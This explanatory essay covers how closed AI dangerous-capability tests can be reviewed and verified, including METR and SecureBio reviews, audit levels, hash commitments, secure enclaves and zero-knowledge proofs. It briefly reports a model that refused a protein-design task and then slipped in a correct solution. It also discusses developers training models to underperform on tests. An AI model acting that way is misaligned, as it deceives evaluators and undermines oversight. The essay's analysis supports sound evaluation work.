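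Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but the first protects Anthropic and the second protects the public, and outsiders can't tell how many passages Anthropic removed only for commercial reasons. Labels giving the reason for each redaction, as in the March report, would have told them.

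By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore weigh nearly all of METR's reasoning in that report, whereas for the November report they have to trust METR's judgement. Infobae reports that METR itself considers this need for trust less than ideal.

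Letting a company veto a review is a more serious problem than letting it redact one, because if a company could quietly block unfavourable reviews, the published ones would be a biased sample. Anthropic had a general veto in March and May 2026, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had followed. METR describes the veto as part of a pilot and wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

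### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

No equivalent review of a developer's closed chemical or biological test appears to have been published. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but METR did not review them and noted that it lacks the relevant expertise. For the company's August report, METR lists reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research, but no review on weapons. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises in its current safety policy only to "work towards a practice of" seeking external review of its risk reports.

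Biosecurity evaluators have mostly done something different, which is to run their own closed tests on the developer's model. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, follows the AEF-1 standard, which it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard's main headings are access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio has published how it meets the standard, together with some additional practices of its own, which include the last two in this list:

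- It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its report.
- It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of the work and sometimes accepts no funding. It discloses which, and never accepts payment that depends on the result.
- It chooses the methods and writes the report. The developer sees the text in advance, but can ask only for the removal of confidential business information.
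- It doesn't give developers the answers or scoring rules for its private tests. It reports only summary scores, so that a company cannot work out which questions to train on.
- It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects its reports if it finds errors.

These terms give the developer much less power than Anthropic had over METR's November report. But they are easier for a developer to accept, because SecureBio needs access to the model, not to the company's internal documents. A reviewer who wants to read the developer's own virology questions has to ask for more and has less bargaining power.

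SecureBio (2026), for example, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it, and 64.7% on a closed test about human pathogens of particular concern. Three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions by hand.

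The model still refused many of the tasks that required it to use biological software, so some safety training evidently remained, and SecureBio reported that the refusals limited what it could conclude. SecureBio also found that the model would sometimes decline a protein-design request and then suggest a "safer" alternative that included a correct solution to the original task. Neither counting refusals as failures nor leaving them out of the score would show this. SecureBio noticed it by reading the transcripts, which outside readers of the report can't do.

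SecureBio did not test systematically how easily a determined user could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help expert attackers plan remained a critical concern. A week was probably too short to settle the matter, but readers can see from the report how long SecureBio had and which questions it left open.

### Government institutes

Government testers have some advantages over nonprofits, since they don't need a developer's money and some of their staff can read classified material. In November 2024 the UK and US AI safety institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1.

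Those reports gave outsiders a second set of results on named models, but the institutes have disclosed much less about the biological tests they run privately for developers. A model report may state that a government institute tested the model and that the developer took the findings into account. Readers can't tell whether the institute saw the developer's test or only ran its own, or whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion. The institute could answer each question in a sentence without revealing any biology.

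Public reports that criticise a model could also make developers less willing to cooperate, since much of this testing depends on voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand information by law. METR, an outside organisation, says it gives the office technical assistance.

### The reviewer's test is closed too

A test by SecureBio or a government institute uses different questions, but these are hidden too. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points. It ran the test at least ten times, so the 0.3 presumably measures how much the score varied from run to run on the same 322 questions. The uncertainty from having only 322 questions is about 5.5 points either way. Readers can calculate that, but they can't check the answer key for errors.

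The developer has a reason to look for errors in the answer key, because an error that raises the model's score could lead to expensive safeguards. But SecureBio withholds the solutions from developers to prevent gaming, so the party most likely to look for such errors can't check the key.

Another evaluator could read the key instead. That evaluator may also make mistakes, but each additional reader leaves fewer errors, so the checking need not go on forever. If one virologist catches a given mistake 60% of the time, two working separately will both miss it 16% of the time, and three will all miss it about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the readers don't tend to miss the same mistakes. Three virologists from different laboratories would therefore be more useful than six from one. The owner could publish how many answers each of them disputed.

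Members of the AI Evaluator Forum would be well placed to check one another's tests, since they already understand the work and don't build the models. But they may share assumptions about the threat, and they might hesitate to embarrass a colleague who will soon be reviewing them, so it would help to include at least one reviewer from outside the field's usual circle.

However, every additional reader is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the second, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An evaluator holding test answers about dangerous viruses would be a more attractive target. Test owners can reduce the risk by having reviewers read the test on site, on a computer with no network connection,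 and take away only notes that someone has checked.

### Tests that only cleared officials can read

Secrecy is greatest in nuclear weapons evaluations, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the developer may not see the questions. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Anthropic supplied a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, and NNSA staff tested whether it could add to nuclear risks. The detailed results are not public.

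The agency also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from an innocent one about topics such as reactors or cancer treatment. The list is sensitive but not classified, so the company's engineers could use it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful prompts in a test set and flagged none of the harmless ones. An AI model had written those prompts. Outsiders can't judge how closely the prompts resemble what people in a real weapons programme would ask, because they can't see the list.

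Heidy Khlaif, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, challenged the work in comments to *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if Claude was never trained on sensitive nuclear material, the NNSA's failure to get dangerous answers from it wouldn't show that the agency's questions were thorough, because the model might lack the information. In her view, a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on commonly available nuclear knowledge would be insufficient. She also objected to bringing private, largely unregulated companies closer to sensitive government data. Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards in advance to address future risks.

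Khlaif's argument about evidence is strong, because a low score can mean either that a model is harmless or that the test is weak, and only someone who has seen the test can tell which. The argument is weaker against the classifier, which could be useful even if today's models know nothing secret. A capable model can still help a weapons programme by putting together scattered pieces of public information, and NNSA staff are better placed than anyone at Anthropic to recognise those pieces.

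The agency could ease the doubt without releasing any questions. For example, it could give them to cleared weapons scientists who had never seen them, and publish how many the scientists answered correctly. If the scientists got nearly all of them right and the model got none, the questions would at least distinguish people who have the knowledge from a model that lacks it. The scientists could also say how many of the questions a weapons programme would consider important. But they would all work for the same government, and critics without clearance could not take part.

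### A union's psychologist

An American labour dispute from the 1970s suggests a way to choose a reviewer critics trust. Detroit Edison, an electricity company in Michigan, used aptitude tests to fill skilled jobs at a power plant. Ten employees represented by a union applied, and none reached the required score. The union filed a grievance and asked for the tests, the employees' answer sheets and their scores.

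The company gave the union studies of the tests' validity but refused to release the questions, because future applicants might learn the answers. It offered to give the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union. The union wanted to see the material itself, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to hand it over, on condition that the union kept it secure.

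In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned that part of the order. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in keeping the tests secret, and doubted that the Board could effectively enforce the conditions against the union. It also saw a risk that the tests would leak by accident.

The company's proposal would suit a closed AI test because it lets the doubting side choose who reads the material without receiving the material itself. The union would have picked a psychologist who shared its suspicions, so it would have had good reason to believe that psychologist if they had found the tests fair. The psychologist's professional duty to keep tests secure would have protected the company. In the same way, Khlaif could nominate a cleared nuclear physicist to read the NNSA's questions, and a group that doubts the evidence on biological risk could nominate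 a virologist to read a developer's questions.

The Detroit union could bargain over this only because labour law entitled it to information relevant to its grievance. People who might be harmed by a badly tested AI model have no comparable right, and nobody has the job of choosing an expert for them, though a legislature or regulator could do it. A leak would also be more dangerous, because an employer can replace a leaked aptitude test but nobody can undo the leak of a virus protocol. The test's owner should therefore be able to reject a nominee on security grounds, but not for having criticised the company.

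### Assurance levels and audit duties

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing nonprofit AVERI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely partly on what the company gives them. Higher levels add access, time and independent confirmation. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

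By this standard, METR's 2025 review was probably close to Level 1, since METR depended on training estimates it couldn't verify. Its November 2026 investigation, with eleven weeks of access and about 15 interviews, came closer to Level 2. For a closed virus test, a Level 1 auditor might read the questions and rubrics the developer hands over. An auditor at a higher level would check that the model was given those questions, rerun the test, and confirm that the developer had not left out a worse result.

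The levels measure what the auditor can know, but the public may still learn very little. METR had more access in November than in any of its earlier reviews of Anthropic, yet it published less of the evidence it relied on. A description of an audit should therefore also state how much of the audit's reasoning others can check.

Most audits of this kind are voluntary. A large developer can comply with California's SB 53 by reporting that no third-party evaluator took part in its risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315 does include audit duties, but how much such duties help with closed tests depends on what the auditor has to examine. If the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its own safety policy, it could confirm, without opening an answer key, that the company ran the required biology tests on time.

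SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an annual third-party audit and let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report. The EU's code of practice asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The company chooses the evaluators. Both texts deal more with whether a review happens and who can read it than with who picks the reviewer.

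### Chosen, paid and bound to secrecy

Researchers in AI ethics have a good reason to doubt that any of these reviewers are outsiders. Raji and colleagues found that in other industries, a third-party audit on the company's terms may work like a self-audit. Anthropic invited METR, decided what it could see and had the power to block two of its reviews. A reviewer who angers a developer may lose access to the next model, so even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to avoid harsh criticism.

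METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations, though companies have given it access to their models and tokens to use them. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much outside funding, METR probably depends on developers more for access than for tokens. SecureBio accepts some developer funding, which exposes it to more financial pressure from developers, but it has the advantage of owning the tests it runs.

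The reviews themselves are the best reply to the objection that a reviewer may be captured. METR published the missing survey answer and its judgement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it reported a faster speed-up than the company's own published figure. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do any of this. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Those conclusions may well have been right, and nothing so far has shown otherwise. But a lenient reviewer would also have agreed each time, so the agreement alone doesn't show that METR's reviews were accurate.

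Secrecy agreements are harder to avoid. Anyone who reads a dangerous answer key, even a reviewer chosen by a critic of the company, would have to promise not to repeat it. This does the public little harm if the promise covers only the virology, but it becomes a problem if the promise also covers the reviewer's opinion of the test, the number of answers she disputed or the fact that a review took place. A reviewer can refuse to sign such terms, or publish them with the review so that readers can see what she was not allowed to disclose.

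Changing who chooses and pays the reviewers would address more of the objection. Developers could pay into a fund that assigned virologists to tests, like the common pool that made environmental auditors more accurate. Someone would still control access to a closed test, whereas Buolamwini chose her own question about face recognition and needed nobody's permission to study it. The fund could at least reserve some places for people whom no developer or evaluator had suggested, such as the technician who knows about bad batches of yeast enzyme.

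## Cryptography and secure hardware for closed tests

A reviewer who reads all 40 questions of the closed virus test can't tell whether the model took that version of the test, or whether it got 24 questions right. The owner could have edited the rubrics before the review. Cryptography and specially built chips can rule out some of this cheating while keeping the questions secret.

| Tool | Who holds the test | Who holds the model | What it proves | To whom |
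|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The test's owner | The developer | The owner has not changed the test since a given date | Anyone to whom the owner opens the test, or part of it |
| Secure enclave | The evaluator | The developer | An agreed program ran this model on this test and produced this result | Both parties, and the public if they publish the signed result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually the developer | The developer | A model with a fixed hash gave these answers to these questions | Anyone who receives the proof |

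### Fixing the test in advance

The sealed exams that Cruz and Aji propose rely on a hash, the short code that changes if anyone alters a file. An owner who never intends to publish a test can use the same method. Before the model takes the test, the evaluator puts the questions, answer keys and marking rules in one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the combined file. Nobody can feasibly recover the virology content from the hash or construct a second file with the same hash. A reviewer who later receives the file and the random number can recompute the hash, which would not match the published one if the evaluator had loosened the marking rules after seeing the scores.

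The random number is needed because anyone can check a guess against a plain hash. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing the hashes of a benchmark's correct answers, so that people can test a model without seeing the answers. If the answer to the yeast question were the single word "ethanol", someone could hash the name of every common laboratory chemical and look for the match. For a dangerous question, an attacker with a chatbot's list of fifteen possible causes could hash all fifteen and learn which one to try. The paper describes its method as "an imperfect balance" between checking knowledge and spreading it. Adding a secret random number stops attackers from checking guesses, but outsiders then can't check answers on their own.

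A dated hash would also help readers check the closed virus test. Its evaluator wrote 45 questions and says it dropped five before anyone took the test, but readers can't verify the timing. If the evaluator had dropped the five after the new model got them all right, the score would have fallen from 64% to 60%. Publishing a hash of the 40-question file before the test would rule this out. An evaluator could still secretly commit to several versions and later reveal only the one that suited it, so the hashes should go into a public register where readers can count them.

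### Opening a random sample

A hash tree lets the evaluator open a few questions without opening the rest. For a 40-question test, the evaluator hashes each question together with its answer key and its own random number, which gives 40 codes. It then hashes the codes in pairs, giving 20 codes, and repeats this until a single code, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. To open question 17 for a cleared virologist, the evaluator gives her the question, its answer key, its random number and the few other codes (six at most) needed to recompute the root. If her result matches the published root, she knows that question 17 was in the test when the root was published. She learns nothing about the other 39 questions.

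A public source of randomness, such as a lottery held after the evaluator publishes the root, should pick the questions, so that the evaluator can't steer her towards the good ones. If a share p of the questions is faulty, each drawn question is sound with probability 1 − p. With k questions drawn:

chance of finding at least one faulty question = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the questions are faulty, a draw of 30 includes at least one of them about 79% of the time, and a draw of 59 does so about 95% of the time. For short tests, the formula underestimates this chance because the virologist never draws the same question twice. If two of the 40 virus questions were faulty, a draw of 30 would include at least one of them 94% of the time, but she would have read three-quarters of the test.

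The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she has a 60% chance of recognising each one, the 79% falls to 60%. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 9.5% of the questions in a large test were faulty, a draw of 30 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

The evaluator may refuse to open a drawn question because it is too dangerous even for this reader. If no one with a higher clearance can read it instead, the published result should count it as unchecked. Otherwise an evaluator could hide its weakest questions by claiming they are too dangerous to show.

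### Mutual privacy

A cryptographic commitment shows that the test stayed the same, but not that the model was run on it. Showing that requires having the model and the questions in the same place, and the model's owner and the test's owner each have reasons not to give theirs to the other.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. It arises when each party needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator of the virus test wants a version of the model without safeguards, and wants to know exactly which version it is testing. The developer does not want anyone else to have that version or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which is hard for the evaluator to give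 without revealing its prompts.

Evaluators who send their questions to a model on the developer's servers have to trust the developer not to record the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. They compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised official emissions tests and changed how their pollution controls worked. A developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is running one.

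They also find compelling the objection that evaluators should work in the open so that others can check the quality of their tests. They answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open in less sensitive fields. Accreditation would show that an evaluator is generally competent, but it would not reveal a wrong answer to a particular question, so it works best together with random sampling.

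The simplest way to protect both sides is to give the model and the test to a third party they both trust. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement among others. But the third party then holds two valuable secrets, and developers may not want to give up that much control.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave does the third party's job with hardware. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check a signature made with that key. For the virus test, the process would go roughly like this:

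1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, and one of them rents a suitable machine.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. (Engineers call this signed report an attestation, but it vouches only for the software, not for the quality of the test.)
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. The report includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
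4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and releases the results that both sides agreed to release. The enclave then shuts down and its memory keys disappear.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test with stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could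 see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a more complete system, built at the University of Cambridge. Its enclave computes the score itself, then signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log. A user chatting with a model inside an enclave can then confirm that the model has the same hash as the one tested.

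The paper reports results for 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, run on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the graphics chip produced 202 a second at $0.12. At those prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

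A short test would still cost little. If a model wrote 800 tokens in answer to each of the 40 virus questions, the enclave would take almost five hours and cost less than $2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on newer graphics chips, which have their own enclaves, to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. The compression is a bigger problem on a dangerous capability test, because it lowers the score and could make a model look safer than the version the public gets.

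### Google's 2026 trial

In August 2026 Google announced the first such test in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the auditing nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and some of them concerned chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

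Unlike the 2024 trial, which used stand-ins, this trial shows that a large company and an outside evaluator can agree to such a test. Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts or running costs. They cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% extra computing, and say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

Code review is hard because each side's program may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets a party black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. Google's model depended on proprietary components that the team couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that not all of the code could be inspected or checked this way.

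Evaluators also had to trust Google's cloud services. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. But the trial ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the software, so Google was helping to confirm that it couldn't read AVERI's prompts. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, and the researchers plan to improve the arrangement. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side, but Google might be reluctant to send the weights of its best model to a competitor's data centre.

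Attackers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of attack, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Nobody could undo a leak of the virus test, so its owner has good reason to keep the most dangerous part out of the machine.

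AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave, so an evaluator using the same method could keep its answer key on its own computers. But then the chip's signature covers only the answers, and readers have to trust the evaluator's marking. Schnabl and colleagues mark the answers inside the enclave, which gives readers a signed score but puts the key at risk. As a compromise, an evaluator could mark the answers outside and commit to the marks with a hash tree, so that a cleared expert could check a random sample.

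The trial also used only a single chip and a small model. The largest models need many chips working together, and an enclave spread over many machines gives attackers more to observe. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. They think enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

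### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. It relies on mathematics rather than a trusted chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to benchmark scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and runs the model on the questions as usual. It then computes a proof that weights with this hash produce the given answer to each question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A further proof can combine the results so that the public sees only the total score.

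The developer computes the proof, so it has to see the questions, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. The method therefore doesn't suit a test like SecureBio's, whose owner wants to keep the solutions from developers. It better suits a developer's own closed test. For example, OpenAI could commit to hashes of TroubleshootingBench and Astra, then prove that Astra scored 48.44% on the hashed test file. Because the answers are free text, the proof would also have to cover the autograder, which is another large model. A proof can't cover grading by a human.

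The developer could still run the test a hundred times and prove only the lowest score. To prevent this, it could first commit to the model and the test, then take the random numbers that determine how the model words its answers from a public lottery.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, which is tiny, and generating one proof took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. Every token a model writes needs its own proof, so at that speed, the 32,000 tokens of the virus test would take one machine almost three years. Generating the proofs also required a 219-gigabyte data file.

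Later systems are much faster. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In 2025 the developers of zkPyTorch reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that speed the virus test would take one machine about 55 days, and many machines could share the work. That might be acceptable for a yearly audit of a small model. But proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, and the most capable models perform far more, so proofs for a model like Astra don't look practical yet.

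### What an authentic score leaves open

These tools would help most with the statistics that the owner of the virus test publishes, which readers currently have to take on trust.

| Published figure | What the tools could establish | What readers would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 24 out of 40 | This model got this score on these questions under these marking rules | That the rules and the answer key are right |
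| Number of attempts | How many runs the public log contains | That nobody tried the test elsewhere first |
| Autograder's error rates | The autograder gave these marks to these answers | The virologist's own marks |
| Results grid for 17 models | Each model's results come from a real run | That nobody had weakened any of the models |
| Experts' votes on each question | Each expert can confirm that the committed file records their own vote correctly | The choice of experts |
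| Gap between shared and held-out questions | The evaluator divided the questions before the test, and this run did not expose them | That nobody had leaked them earlier |

This would be an improvement, because calculations such as a confidence interval or a kappa are only as reliable as the numbers that go into them. An outsider who found a suspicious item in the results grid could also be sure that the pattern did not come from miscopied or invented data.

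These tools can't fix a bad test. If the yeast question gave away its answer by mentioning the new bottle, an enclave would still sign the inflated score. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about agreements between countries. Because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, important properties of a model may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the security problems.

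More secrecy can even hide faults. If an enclave released only a total score, nobody could read the transcripts, where OpenAI and SecureBio noticed problems that the scores had hidden. It would be better for the evaluator to receive the full answers, as AVERI did, and keep them for a cleared reviewer.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated benchmark with an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance. This fits tests on which developers want high scores, but a student who wants to fail doesn't need to see the questions. If a developer had trained its model to do badly on anything about viruses, the chip's report of a low score would be accurate.

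The hash of the weights gives some protection, because it identifies the model that failed. If users could confirm that the public model had the same hash, a developer that weakened its model for the test would have to release the weakened version, and would lose customers who need a competent biology assistant. But evaluators prefer to test a version without safeguards, which will have a different hash from the public one. In the preparation step of Schnabl and colleagues' system, an enclave certifies that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that this step could also cover later training. An enclave could in principle certify that the tested and public versions came from the same original, although nobody seems to have done this for a large model.

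Even an honest developer's model may do worse than it could if the evaluator prompts it badly. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early outside audit by the group that became METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead of watching them work. That would help with the virus test, but only if the developer gave advice before the run, because nobody at the company could see the questions or answers afterwards.
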